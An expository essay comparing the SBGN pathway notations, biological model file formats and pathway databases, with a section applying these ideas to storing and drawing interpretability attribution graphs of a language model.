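The nodes in an AF map represent the activities of molecules rather than the molecules. A protein that acts both as a kinase and as a scaffold for other proteins can have two nodes. Arcs run from one activity to another, with no process in between, and represent stimulation, inhibition or a similar influence.

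AF maps are short and keep the order in which influences pass along a chain. They are also useful when biologists know that deleting a gene weakens some response but don't know how. However, an arc doesn't show which biochemical step it stands for, the same ambiguity that Kitano found in informal drawings. AF is also unsuitable for showing two molecules binding or separating, or for proteins with many states.

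| | PD | ER | AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building block | A pool of molecules in one state and place | A kind of molecule, drawn once | An activity |
| Time | Sequence of events | No sequence | Sequence of influences |
| Biochemical meaning | Unambiguous | Unambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Main weakness | Number of states and processes | Creation, destruction and transport | Binding and molecules with many states |
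| Works best for | Metabolism and step-by-step mechanisms | Signalling proteins with many sites | Simple signalling and the effects of genes |

Modellers can use the languages for different kinds of model. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* pairs PD with models of reaction rates, ER with rule-based models, and AF with qualitative models, which leave out amounts.

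*Translation of SBGN maps*, a paper on converting PD maps to AF, describes the three languages as levels of abstraction of the same knowledge. This fits PD and AF well, but ER isn't simply a halfway stage between them, because it omits the sequence of events, which both others show, and can express some things that PD can't. For example, if a receptor becomes more active when a small molecule binds it, a PD map can show the complex forming but needs an extra mark to show that the complex is more active. An ER map can show this directly, with an influence from the binding to the receptor's activity.

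### ERK, MEK and U0126 in three languages

MEK phosphorylates ERK at two amino acids, a threonine and a tyrosine. The drug U0126 binds MEK and blocks its action.

The PD map has four symbols for ERK: one with no phosphates, one with a phosphate on the threonine, one with a phosphate on the tyrosine, and one with both. Four processes connect them, since either site can gain its phosphate first, and MEK has a catalysis arc to each of these processes. A fifth process, an association, joins MEK and U0126 into a complex. In total, the map has seven pools, five process nodes and fifteen arcs. Balancing the reactions would also require showing ATP as an input and ADP as an output for each of the four phosphorylations.

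This map has no inhibition arcs. It represents the effect of U0126 by putting MEK in the complex in a separate pool from free MEK, and that pool has no catalysis arcs. The reader has to infer from this what the drug does to ERK.

On the ER map, ERK, MEK and U0126 each appear once. ERK has two state variables, one for each site, and an assignment arc to each shows that the site can gain a phosphate. MEK stimulates both assignments. A line between MEK and U0126 shows that they can bind, and two dots on that line stand for the bound pair. From each dot, an absolute inhibition leads to one of MEK's two stimulation arcs. There have to be two dots because the grammar allows only one influence to leave each. A label reading "cis" on the inhibitions means that the drug disables the particular MEK molecule it is attached to, and not every MEK in the cell. The whole map amounts to a few sentences:

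- The threonine and the tyrosine of ERK can each gain a phosphate.
- If MEK exists, each of these changes is more likely.
- MEK can bind U0126.
- When a MEK molecule has U0126 attached, it never promotes either change.

The AF map has three nodes and two arcs, which show that U0126 inhibits MEK's activity and that MEK's activity stimulates ERK's. This map is the easiest of the three to remember and is probably what most biologists would draw on a whiteboard. But it doesn't show that ERK has two phosphorylation sites, or whether one phosphate is enough to activate it. It would also look the same if U0126 destroyed MEK instead of binding it.

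Suppose biologists then found that the threonine could gain its phosphate only after the tyrosine had one. The PD map would get smaller, losing one form of ERK and two processes. The ER map would get larger, because it would need a new rule that the second phosphate requires the first. The AF map wouldn't change. PD maps are largest, and ER maps smallest, when the sites don't affect each other or aren't known to.

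### How the number of states grows

If a protein has *n* sites, each with or without a phosphate, and no site affects another, the protein has 2^*n* states. When one site gains a phosphate, the other *n* − 1 sites can be in any of 2^(*n*−1) arrangements, and PD treats each arrangement as a different reaction. Any of the *n* sites can gain the phosphate, so there are *n* × 2^(*n*−1) phosphorylations.

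| Sites | States in PD | Single-site phosphorylations in PD | State variables on one ER node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (ERK) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 10 |

These numbers leave out the phosphatases that remove the phosphates. A change that one enzyme drives forwards and another drives backwards needs two process nodes, so including phosphatases would give the ten-site protein 10,240 processes. If a second protein could bind to every form, the number of states would double to 2,048, and the binding would add further processes.

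PD has no general way to abbreviate this. Balci and colleagues require every state variable to have a definite value, so an author can't draw a form of ERK with a phosphate on the threonine and "any" value on the tyrosine. They admit that this makes some processes hard to draw, but they want the information a map gives about a molecule to stay true along a whole path. If a symbol could mean "phosphate or no phosphate", a reader who followed an arrow out of it wouldn't know which of the two forms the arrow applied to.

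One way around the problem is to count phosphates without naming the sites. Balci and colleagues do this in their opening example, a map of the same kinase cascade, where ERK has one variable with the value "P" or "2P". A ten-site protein drawn this way has eleven forms instead of 1,024. The method works as long as only the number of phosphates matters. If a phosphate on the threonine has a different effect from one on the tyrosine, the method merges two forms that should be separate.

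The equivalence operator, added in Version 2.0, lets an author group similar molecules. For example, an author can define a general pool called "MAPK" that covers the proteins ERK1 and ERK2, and draw each process once for both. But the author then can't also draw the phosphorylation of ERK1 separately, because the map would include that reaction twice.

ER avoids the growth shown in the table because one rule about the threonine applies whatever the state of the tyrosine. The map stays this small only if the protein's sites behave independently. If every phosphate on a ten-site protein made each of the other sites more or less likely to gain one, the ER map would need 90 more influences, one for each ordered pair of sites. If each of the 5,120 phosphorylations had its own rate, with no simpler pattern, ER would need about as many rules as PD has processes. Real proteins are presumably somewhere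 in between, and biologists have to find out where by experiment.

### Why the designers kept three languages

The designers decided against merging the three languages into one for two reasons. A single diagram would have to contain every interaction at every level of detail, which was the problem they had created separate languages to avoid. They also thought the languages differ too much in what their symbols mean to be merged.

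A box marked "ERK" illustrates the second reason. In PD it stands for ERK molecules in one state, in ER for ERK molecules in any state, and in AF for something that ERK does. Suppose a merged map had an inhibition arc from a drug to this box. In AF, the arc would mean that the drug reduces ERK's activity. PD and ER don't allow the arc, because their influences have to end on a process or a relationship. A reader would have to know which language each box came from before interpreting any line attached to it.

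Engineers manage with several kinds of diagram for the same device, such as block diagrams and circuit diagrams, and the SBGN languages share symbols wherever the concepts match. Even so, someone has to learn all three languages, and a laboratory with both a PD map and an ER map of the same pathway has to correct both when it finds a mistake.

The designers didn't want AF maps to exist alone, because AF arcs leave the biochemistry undefined. They wanted authors to provide detailed PD and ER maps as well, where possible, and to use the AF version only for viewing. Readers could then look up what an arc stood for in the detailed maps. The designers also expected that software would often be able to produce AF maps from the PD and ER maps.

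This is good advice when the details are known, but one of the main reasons for using AF is that nobody knows them yet. A biologist who has found only that one gene affects another can't draw a PD map showing how. Because the advice applies only "where possible", it doesn't cover many of the AF maps that most need support. For these, notes on the evidence like Kohn's would be more useful than a second diagram.

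### Colour, position and line thickness

Authors can use colour on an SBGN map for emphasis or to add information, but the map must mean the same without it. Symbol size, position and line thickness have no meaning, so two maps with the same symbols and connections are the same map even if their colours and layouts differ.

The designers had practical reasons for this rule. Photocopiers and fax machines remove colour and can make a thick line look thin. Shrinking a figure to fit a journal column can make dashed lines look solid. Shades and line widths are hard to keep consistent by hand. Fax machines matter less now, but readers still print in black and white, and some can't tell red from green. The rule also lets software rearrange a map without changing its meaning.

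Some visual differences matter. A filled arrowhead in PD means production and an empty one means stimulation. A molecule drawn inside the nucleus is located there, but its exact position within the nucleus has no meaning. A clone marker needs a shade that differs from the rest of the symbol, but any shade or texture will do. The designers kept the distinctions that remain visible in a bad photocopy, and they put quantities into text. If two molecules of a sugar enter a reaction, the person drawing the map writes "2" on the arc instead of making it twice as thick.

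The position of a symbol can confuse readers even when it has no meaning. Balci and colleagues warn that a random layout can hide the structure of a network, and they require that lines not run along each other and that symbols not overlap. They also recommend few crossings, short lines and a consistent direction for successive processes, though a map that ignored these recommendations would still be valid, but hard to read.

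### The Dallas circuit in three views

Researchers could draw the Dallas circuit in three ways that roughly correspond to PD, ER and AF. The three views below are invented examples, not taken from Anthropic or the SBGN project. They follow one feature in the "Texas" box, and this feature responds to text about the state's law and government. Suppose it is active on two words in the prompt, "Dallas" and the final "is".

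The view closest to PD has **one node per feature and token position**. The Texas-law feature has two nodes, just as ERK has a separate symbol for each of its states. An attribution graph already has this form before anyone groups its features. Token positions work rather like compartments: the same feature over two words counts as two nodes, just as PD treats calcium in two compartments as two pools. An arrow from the Dallas features to the first Texas-law node, and others from that node to the features over "is", would show where in the sentence each step takes place.

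The resemblance to PD has limits. A process in PD uses up one pool to make another, but the Dallas features stay active after they activate the Texas ones. This view therefore needs only the influences, not the consumption and production arcs. A PD map also grows with the number of states because it includes every state a protein can take, whereas this view avoids that growth by including only what happened on one prompt. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and this view would show one of them.

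Some of PD's other glyphs would be useful to interpretability researchers. The symbol for an unspecified entity, which biologists use when they have inferred that something exists but don't know what it is, could represent error nodes. The omitted-process symbol could show where pruning removed intermediate steps. A question mark could mark steps that no one has yet tested in the original model.

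This view does not describe the feature in general. A reader has to find both nodes to see everything the Texas-law feature does on this prompt, and needs other graphs to see what it does on other prompts.

**One node per feature, with its rules of influence.** The Texas-law feature now appears once, as ERK does in ER, and the arrows stand for rules:

- If the Dallas features are active, the Texas-law feature becomes more active.
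- If the Texas-law feature is active, the "say Austin" features become more active.
- If the "say a capital" features are active, the "say Austin" features become more active.

ER's "cis" and "trans" labels distinguish effects within one molecule from effects between molecules. Diagrams of neural networks could use them to distinguish influences within one token position from influences between positions, which need different evidence. The part of a within-position influence that bypasses attention depends mainly on fixed weights, so researchers could estimate a rule for it once and use it on many prompts. An influence between positions also depends on the prompt's attention patterns, so researchers can't get a general rule from one graph. They would have to compare many prompts and state when the rule holds.

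This view omits the order of the steps and the words at which they occur, so a reader could no longer tell that the model processed "Dallas" before it computed an answer at "is". It also handles general patterns badly. The experiments that swapped in other states' features suggest a pattern that covers many states. An ER map would need separate rules for each state, even if a single mechanism covers them all, because Sorokin and colleagues leave generic entities to a future level.

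The last view has one node per concept, so the Texas-law feature goes into a box called "Texas" with several others. Dallas leads to Texas, which together with "say a capital" leads to "say Austin", which leads to the answer. This view is close to the published figure and, like an AF map, is the version people will remember.

A concept map omits the individual features, any of which might behave differently from the others in its box on another prompt, and the separate connections behind each arrow. The designers' advice about AF applies here with few changes. It is easier to follow than in biology because researchers who draw a concept map have usually just computed the detailed graph behind it, so they can publish both.

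They would also need to publish the list of features in each box. Software can turn a PD map into an AF map by fixed rules, but researchers grouped the Dallas features by hand. Without the list, nobody else could derive the simple graph from the detailed one, or check whether a different grouping would give a different circuit.

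## Keeping the model separate from its drawing

A circuit diagram has no room for the list of features behind each box, so researchers have to keep that list in an accompanying file. Biologists have the same problem on a larger scale. A drawing of MEK phosphorylating ERK combines four kinds of information: a claim about molecules, perhaps an equation for the speed of the reaction, identifiers for the two proteins, and the position of each symbol on the page. An ordinary image file stores all four only as pixels, so a biologist who wants to simulate the reaction, or just move ERK to the left, has to start again.

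Biologists now have file formats that keep most of this information apart. BioPAX (Biological Pathway Exchange) stores claims about molecules and the evidence for them. SBML (Systems Biology Markup Language) stores a model's equations. Files in both formats identify molecules by their entries in outside databases. For drawings, biologists can use SBGN-ML, which stores SBGN maps, or two optional SBML packages: Layout for positions and sizes, and Render for colours, shapes and line styles.

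The formats change slowly. BioPAX has been at Level 3 since 2010 (Beust, Becker and colleagues, *BioPAX in 2024*, 2024). In 2024, *Specifications of standards in systems and synthetic biology* listed the current versions as SBML Level 3 Version 2, Version 1 of both SBML drawing packages, and SBGN-ML 0.3.

### MEK and ERK in SBML, BioPAX and SBGN-ML

Suppose a biologist wants to record that MEK adds one phosphate to ERK. In SBML, ERK and phosphorylated ERK are two "species", the SBML word for pools of molecules, and a reaction turns one into the other. MEK is a "modifier", which affects the reaction without being used up. The reaction also has a rate law, which could be

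rate = *k* × [MEK] × [ERK] / (*K* + [ERK])

The square brackets stand for concentrations. *K* is the concentration of ERK at which the reaction runs at half its top speed, and *k* sets the top speed for a given amount of MEK. With invented values of 2 per minute for *k*, 0.5 units of MEK, and 1 unit each for *K* and ERK, the rate is 0.5 units per minute. A simulator recalculates the rate as ERK is used up.

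A simulator would give the same results if the species had the names A and B. To say what the species are, a modeller adds annotations, which link parts of the model to databases. Heydarabadipour, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Antimony 3*, a paper on a plain-text language that software can translate into SBML and back. It comes from a model of cdc2, the cell-division kinase in Kitano's yeast example, and the phosphorylation takes up one line:

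`reaction5: M => MI; cell*M*reaction5_V2*(reaction5_K2 + M)^-1`

M and MI are the active and inactive forms of cdc2, and "cell" is the volume they are in. Annotations link both forms to the same entry in UniProt, a protein database, and a qualifier marks each as a version of that protein. Another annotation gives the reaction the standard enzyme classification number for a group of kinases that phosphorylate tyrosines. But the kinase isn't one of the model's species. Its strength is part of the constant V2, so a program that drew a map from this file would have no molecule to put at the start of the catalysis arc.

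A modeller can also label the reaction with a term from the Systems Biology Ontology (SBO), a list of defined concepts with numbers, such as SBO:0000216 for phosphorylation. Every SBGN symbol corresponds to an SBO term, so software can choose the right symbol for any part of an SBML model labelled with an SBO term.

A BioPAX file consists of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The phosphorylation reaction has ERK on its left and phosphorylated ERK on its right. A separate "catalysis" has MEK as its controller and the reaction as what it controls. Both forms of ERK point to one shared reference, which points to UniProt, so a program can tell that they are the same protein without comparing names. According to *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology*, BioPAX files can also include the articles and types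 of experiment that support a claim, and how confident the curators are in it. BioPAX files can't store the rate law or positions on a page.

SBGN-ML represents the same reaction as two protein symbols (one with a phosphate in its state variable), a process square, and arcs for consumption, production and catalysis. Each symbol has coordinates and a size. The drawing and the claim are the same thing, so deleting the arc from MEK also deletes the statement that MEK catalyses the reaction.

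| | SBML core | BioPAX | SBGN-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two forms of ERK | Two species, linked by annotations if at all | Two proteins with a shared reference | Two symbols with different state variables |
| MEK's role | Modifier, and a term in the rate law | Controller of a catalysis | Start of a catalysis arc |
| Speed | Rate law | No | No |
| Evidence | Optional annotations | Articles, experiments, confidence | Optional annotations |
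| Position | Only with the Layout package | No | Coordinates for every symbol |

### Losses in conversion

A program that converts the SBML file to SBGN-ML has to drop the rate law. If the file has no layout, the program also has to make up the positions of the symbols. Converting the result back to SBML gives a reaction without a rate law, which nobody can simulate until someone restores it.

Heydarabadipour and colleagues report that earlier versions of Antimony dropped the annotations when someone translated an SBML model into Antimony and back. The equations stayed intact, but the file no longer identified the molecules.

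Copies of a molecule cause a different problem. If a map shows ATP in five places, an SBML layout can have five symbols that all refer to one species. In SBGN-ML, each copy has a clone marker, but nothing in the file links the copies to each other. *Closing the gap between formats for storing layout information in systems biology* (Hoksza, Gawron and colleagues, 2019) notes that software can match them only by comparing their names and types.

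Even formats meant for analysis can omit a molecule's role in a reaction. *Graph Models for Biological Pathway Visualization* (Wu, Nöllenburg and Viola, 2021) describes several ways to store the same reactions before anyone draws them. One is the stoichiometric matrix, a table with a row for each molecule and a column for each reaction. In the column for the reaction in which MEK phosphorylates ERK, ERK would have −1 and phosphorylated ERK +1. MEK would have 0, the same as a molecule that takes no part, because the reaction doesn't use it up.

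Beust and colleagues compared BioPAX files from five pathway databases and found that only Reactome and PathBank made much use of the part of BioPAX that records the order of steps. They warn against reading too much into such gaps, because a database may never have had the information, the converter may have left it out, or BioPAX may have no place for it. Someone with only the exported file often can't tell which. Small inconsistencies can also make a search that works on one file find nothing in another. For example, Reactome's own export has "UniProt" where other files have "uniprot".

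Hoksza and colleagues ran the most thorough test of conversion. They tried to open and export three networks from a map of Parkinson's disease in a range of programs. The smallest network had 37 molecules and 20 reactions, and the largest had about 5,500 molecules and nearly 2,500 reactions. Of the diagram editors, only CellDesigner and Newt worked without major problems, and neither could export SBML with a layout. Vanted, the only editor that could read SBML layouts, drew every molecule as an ellipse and left out the cell compartments in the two larger networks. An unfinished converter from SBML to SBGN-ML gave every symbol a size of zero and put them all at the same point.

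The test files may have caused some of these failures. Hoksza and colleagues made the SBML and SBGN-ML versions with their own converter, and one program that rejected all the SBGN-ML versions could open its own sample files. However, Vanted also failed to open SBGN-ML files exported from Newt, which were made without that converter. The tests are from 2019, and some of the programs have probably improved since. *Systems biology graphical notation markup language (SBGNML) version 0.3* added annotations, colours and submaps to make exchange with SBML and BioPAX easier. But Heydarabadipour and colleagues say that most SBML models still don't have a layout.

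### What the separation allows and what it costs

Another example in *Antimony 3* defines a reaction that consumes pyruvate in one line, then uses 65 more to specify where the symbols go and how the arrows curve. A modeller could delete or replace those 65 lines without changing the reaction. The Layout package lets one SBML file contain several drawings of the same model, so a correction to a reaction applies to all of them.

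Software can also produce simpler graphs from a detailed record. Beust and colleagues reduced Reactome's pathway for EGF receptor signalling from 323 nodes and 576 edges to 16 nodes and 21 edges by keeping only the sequence of reactions and subpathways. They also wanted to remove shortcuts that have nothing to do with the biology. In the full BioPAX graph, every item links to a node for its source database, so any two molecules are at most two steps apart. A program looking for the shortest route between two proteins would find the one through that database node.

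Shared identifiers, such as links to the same UniProt entry, help a program combine two files even when one calls a protein ERK2 and the other calls it MAPK1. More than 85% of the protein entries in Reactome, HumanCyc and PathBank had a UniProt link. Some of the others can't have one because they stand for groups. Reactome's entry "Insulin-like growth factors", for example, covers two interchangeable proteins, each with its own UniProt entry.

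The BioPAX validator can automatically find badly formed statements, but no tool checks whether the biology makes sense. Beust and colleagues say that inconsistencies are frequent.

The main drawback of this separation is that positions often mean something to the author, although SBGN gives them no meaning. An author might put two alternative routes to ERK side by side so that readers compare them. Exporting the map without its layout keeps every connection but loses the comparison. *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways* advises authors to save a map in the editor's richest format, as an image, and as SBGN-ML. This preserves the arrangement but leaves three files to update. A program still can't read why the routes are side by side unless the author writes the reason down, perhaps in a note or as a named group.

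A model and its drawing can also become inconsistent when they are kept in separate files. Modellers who want to show simulation results on a map often have the equations in an SBML file and the drawing in an SBGN-ML file. Hoksza and colleagues warn that the two files share no identifiers, so matching their molecules is very prone to error. Putting both files into one archive, as some repositories do, doesn't solve this.

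### Published models that nobody could rerun

A published paper can have a clear pathway diagram and still leave out what a reader needs to run the model. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) assessed 455 published models in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*. According to the summary in *Model Integration in Computational Biology*, they couldn't reproduce 49% of the models from the information in the papers. They later got 12% of the models working through trial corrections or with the authors' help, but the remaining 37% never worked. The papers lacked parameter values or starting concentrations, or gave equations that were inconsistent with the model.

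An SBML file contains a model's equations but not the instructions for producing a figure from them, such as how long to run the simulation or which values to change. Another format, SED-ML, records these instructions. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* (Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) checked the SED-ML files in BioModels, a large public collection of models. Except for five that someone had written by hand, all the files pointed to a "model.xml" that didn't exist, so evidently nobody had tried to run them.

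After fixing hundreds of errors, Smith and colleagues got matching results from at least two simulators for 932 of 1,055 models (88%). For 579 of the models, they had no record of the original simulation and used a generic one, which doesn't reproduce any published figure. So the 88% only shows how often simulators agree about a model, and even getting them to agree took work. On the first model in the collection, one simulator produced negative concentrations and another didn't. Both had an "absolute tolerance" setting with the same default value, but one rescaled it by the starting amount of each molecule.

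### Storing attribution graphs

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used circuit-tracer, an open-source program, to compute attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They took five passages per feature from Neuronpedia, a website that collects features along with passages on which they are active. A language model, GPT-5 mini, described each feature based on its passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then used the descriptions to sort the features into supernodes.

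The connections, descriptions and groupings therefore come from separate steps, and a researcher can redo one without redoing the others. Patel and colleagues automatically regrouped 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand. They then gave a language model the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and asked which feature belonged to the supernode. The model chose correctly 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groups of roughly similar size, where guessing would give 10%. This test favours the automatic method because that method grouped features by their descriptions, ignoring their layers, token positions and connections. When the model had to pick out passages instead, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

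The automatic method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. This is good evidence that the method can find an expected step, though the researchers knew what to look for.

Descriptions and groupings need separate records because a description belongs to a feature and can be reused on any prompt, while a grouping belongs to one graph. Patel and colleagues suggest that on the Dallas prompt, nearby Southern states might share a supernode while Texas has its own, and that a prompt about Georgia would need a different division.

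Equations are harder to separate from the rest. The numbers in an attribution graph are calculated for one prompt, so the graph is more like the output of a simulation than an SBML model. Recomputing it requires the original model, the trained features and the attention patterns from that prompt. Names are only partly covered, because a layer and a number identify a feature exactly within one trained set but not across sets, and there is no equivalent of UniProt to connect features in different sets.

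To let other researchers check and redraw a graph, a shared file format would have to record:

- the exact model, the trained set of features, and the prompt as tokens;
- every node and edge with its value, including error nodes, and the pruning threshold (in Patel and colleagues' work, graphs had about 585 features at one threshold and 40 to 80 at a stricter one);
- each feature's description, with the passages behind it and the person or program that wrote it;
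- each supernode's members, who grouped them, and why;
- any experiments on the original model, with the features changed, the size of the change, and the result;
- one or more layouts, which refer to the nodes by the same identifiers as the graph.

The list of experiments would do the job that SED-ML does for simulations. Software should also reload each file and recompute the graph before publication, since a missing "model.xml" went unnoticed in BioModels for years.

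## Where a pathway begins and ends

A file can record exactly which reactions belong to a pathway, but someone has to choose them first. Biology only partly determines the choice, because reactions share molecules and almost any chain of them continues into others. The one-line map of the ERK chain began with EGF outside the cell. An equally correct version, in *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026), begins a step earlier, when an enzyme cuts EGF loose from a longer protein in the cell membrane. It also includes LRIG1, a protein that counteracts the signal and sends the receptor for destruction.

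A pathway's reactions happen whether or not anyone draws them, but its borders may be only the decision of a curator, the person who reads the literature and enters the results in a database. If the borders were facts about the cell, they should be in roughly the same places in databases that cover the same biology.

### How KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways choose

Curators of KEGG (the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, public since December 1995) draw its maps by hand from published papers. Most boxes on a map stand for "KOs", and each KO covers the genes that do the same job in different species. As *KEGG* (2025) explains, this lets software connect any newly sequenced genome to the maps. A reference map can therefore contain reactions from many organisms without any single organism having them all. *Enzyme Databases in the Era of Omics and Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this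 with MetaCyc, a database that includes only pathways that occur as drawn. Software makes a human version of a KEGG map by marking the boxes for which the human genome has a gene.

KEGG has global maps, overview maps and regular maps, and within these, small functional units called modules. In November 2026, it had 588 pathway entries and 583 modules. Software can check whether an organism has all the genes that a module needs. KEGG's release notes for July 2026 describe running this check on the combined genes of two organisms, such as an animal and the bacteria living inside its cells, to see whether together they complete any further modules. KEGG also maps the nitrogen cycle, which involves several groups of organisms, so some of its pathways are not contained in a single cell.

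Reactome covers human biology. In September 2025 it had 16,002 reactions in 2,825 pathways, grouped under 29 "superpathways" such as the immune system (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025, *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*). Curators with doctorates write the entries, and outside experts review them. The curators cite a few authoritative papers for each process instead of everything published on it. A reader can go down from "Metabolism" through "Carbohydrate metabolism", "Glucose metabolism" and "Glycolysis" to the single step in which the enzyme aldolase splits a sugar.

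Reactome's basic unit is the reaction. One reaction leads to another when its product takes part in the second, and these links can cross between pathways. The pathway names therefore label parts of one continuous network. Some boundaries exist only to save work. Cells copy every protein-coding gene into RNA in much the same way, so Reactome's curators describe the process in full once and elsewhere use a single "omitted" event for the gene concerned.

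WikiPathways began in 2007 as an experiment in whether biologists would edit pathways as people edit Wikipedia. *WikiPathways 2024* (Agrawal, Balcı and colleagues, 2023) reports that by late 2023, 906 people had made 46,923 edits, and the collection had 1,913 pathways for 27 species, including 866 human pathways. An author draws a pathway and submits it, software checks it, and a volunteer from a weekly rota may then accept it, fix it or send it back. The author decides where the pathway begins and ends, unless the reviewer objects. The site groups pathways by organism, research community and subject tags rather than arranging them in a tree, so one pathway can be in several groups.

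| | KEGG | Reactome | WikiPathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the border | KEGG's curators | Curators, with outside reviewers | The author, subject to review |
| Species | Many combined on one reference map | Human, with computed versions for 14 others | 27, each with its own maps |
| Nesting | Global, overview and regular maps; modules | Superpathways down to single reactions | Tags and collections |
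| Size | 588 pathway entries, 583 modules | 2,825 pathways, 16,002 reactions | 1,913 pathways |

The totals don't measure how much biology each database covers, because each counts something different as a pathway. Wishart, Li and colleagues (2019) report more than 110,000 pathways in only ten organisms in *PathBank*. They aimed to provide a pathway for every protein and a map for every metabolite, which leads to far more maps than KEGG's approach does.

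All of them are also unfinished. In June 2026 Reactome included 11,694 of an estimated 20,533 human proteins, so a protein may be outside a pathway only because no curator has worked on it yet.

### The citric acid cycle

Cells use the citric acid cycle to extract energy from acetyl-CoA, a small molecule they make from sugars, fats and proteins. Acetyl-CoA joins a molecule called oxaloacetate to form citrate, and a series of reactions then turns citrate back into oxaloacetate. Before the pyruvate from glycolysis can enter the cycle, an enzyme complex called pyruvate dehydrogenase has to convert it to acetyl-CoA.

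KEGG's reference map of the cycle includes the pyruvate dehydrogenase step, reactions that lead from oxaloacetate back towards glucose, and enzymes that some bacteria use in place of the human ones. KEGG's module for the cycle leaves out the pyruvate dehydrogenase step, and Reactome puts that step in a neighbouring pathway for pyruvate metabolism. WikiPathways has a human map of the cycle and a separate map of pyruvate dehydrogenase deficiency.

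KEGG's map includes pyruvate dehydrogenase in the citric acid cycle, while Reactome places it in an adjacent pathway. Two researchers using these databases would therefore find that a patient's mutation in a pyruvate dehydrogenase gene affects different pathways, even though they would agree about the chemistry.

Stobbe, Houten and colleagues (2011) measured this kind of disagreement in *Critical assessment of human metabolic pathway databases*. They compared the genes, enzyme classes and reactions in five databases of human metabolism, including KEGG and Reactome. Between them, the databases contained 6,968 reactions, and all five agreed on only 3%. Even for the citric acid cycle, which biochemists have known since the 1930s, they agreed on only 5 of 30 reactions.

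Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the databases describe the same chemistry. Some split a conversion into more steps than others do, or list more alternative starting molecules. For example, one map can show citrate becoming isocitrate in one step, while another shows two steps with cis-aconitate as an intermediate. A count of reactions then finds three in total and none in common, although both maps describe the same enzyme doing the same job. Missing identifiers and ambiguous names also made some matching reactions look different. But the databases also differed in content, and Stobbe and colleagues concluded that they partly complement one another. The figures are from 2011, and the databases have since changed a great deal.

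### Evidence that some borders are real

Green and Karp (2006), in *The outcomes of pathway database computations depend on pathway ontology*, examined whether some pathway boundaries match the cell's biology better than others. They compared KEGG with BioCyc, a family of databases that includes MetaCyc. BioCyc's curators try to make each pathway a unit that evolution has conserved and that a single organism often regulates as a whole. They end it at stable molecules that many other reactions use. KEGG's pathways were 4.2 times larger on average than BioCyc's.

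Green and Karp tested the two approaches with several methods of judging from genomes whether two genes work together. For example, genes that lie close to each other in many species are more likely to have related functions. By every method, two genes picked at random from a BioCyc pathway were more likely to be related in function than two from a KEGG pathway.

Karp's own group produces BioCyc, and a test like this favors small pathways, since two genes in a short chain are probably only a few steps apart. Still, some pathway borders do correspond to something in the cell. In the bacterium *E. coli*, five genes for making the amino acid tryptophan lie in a row, and the cell copies them into RNA together. A curator who draws a border around the reactions these genes control follows a division the cell already makes. Human genes are seldom arranged this way, so the borders of human pathways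 have less support of this kind.

Borders could therefore be well founded for some pathways and mostly a matter of convenience for others, and a typical map doesn't show which.

### When the border decides the result

The most common use of WikiPathways, according to Agrawal and colleagues, is enrichment analysis along with making figures for publication. A researcher starts with a list of genes from an experiment, such as those more active in a tumour than in healthy tissue, and asks whether a pathway contains more of them than chance would explain. If the background has *N* genes, the pathway has *K*, the list has *n*, and *k* of the listed genes are in the pathway, the probability of finding at least that many by chance is

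P(X ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*K*, *i*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*), summed over *i* from *k* upwards

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The pathway's border affects *K*, and often *k*.

In *Using the Reactome Database* (Rothfels, Milacic and colleagues, 2023), the pathway "DNA Repair" had 315 proteins, and "Nucleotide Excision Repair", one of its seven subpathways, had 110. In this kind of repair, the cell cuts out a damaged stretch of one DNA strand and fills the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that an experiment produces a list of 100 proteins from a background of 11,000. By chance, about one of the 100 should be in Nucleotide Excision Repair and about three in DNA Repair as a whole.

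| Proteins from the list | Nucleotide Excision Repair (110 proteins) | DNA Repair (315 proteins) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in DNA Repair, all in the subpathway | *p* = 0.0005 | *p* = 0.07 |
| 9 in DNA Repair, 2 in the subpathway | *p* = 0.26 | *p* = 0.002 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the list in the top row is significant for the small pathway but not for the large one. The large pathway's extra 205 proteins add no matches, but they make six matches more likely by chance. The list in the bottom row gives the opposite result because its matches are spread across several kinds of repair. The test can therefore miss a narrow effect when the pathway is large and a broad effect when it is small.

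The number of pathways matters too, because a researcher who tests many of them will find some low *p*-values by chance. Analysis programs therefore apply a correction. Under the strictest common method, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests, a value of 0.0005 would just remain significant with 100 tests but not with 1,000. Dividing the same biology into more pathways therefore makes each test more specific but requires a stricter correction.

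Reactome gives results at both levels, so its users can see the contrast, whereas users of a database with only one of these borders would get one answer. Borders also change over time. Li and colleagues advise researchers to record which quarterly release of Reactome they used, because updates can change the results. WikiPathways' permanent links always lead to the latest version of a pathway, so anyone who wants to cite an older version has to archive a copy.

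In *The Impact of Pathway Database Choice on Statistical Enrichment Analysis and Predictive Modeling*, Mubeen, Hoyt and colleagues (2019) ran the same analyses on five cancer datasets with KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways. Pathways that were supposed to be equivalent gave different enrichment results. The choice of database also changed how well machine-learning models made predictions about patients, though the size of the effect depended on the dataset.

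### Matching and merging pathways

One response is to work out which pathways in different databases correspond. ComPath, a 2018 project by several of the same researchers, had curators compare the names and contents of pathways in the three databases. They recorded two relations, "equivalent to" and "part of". The distinction matters in cases like DNA repair, where matching a subpathway in one database to the whole pathway in another would produce the contradiction in the table above.

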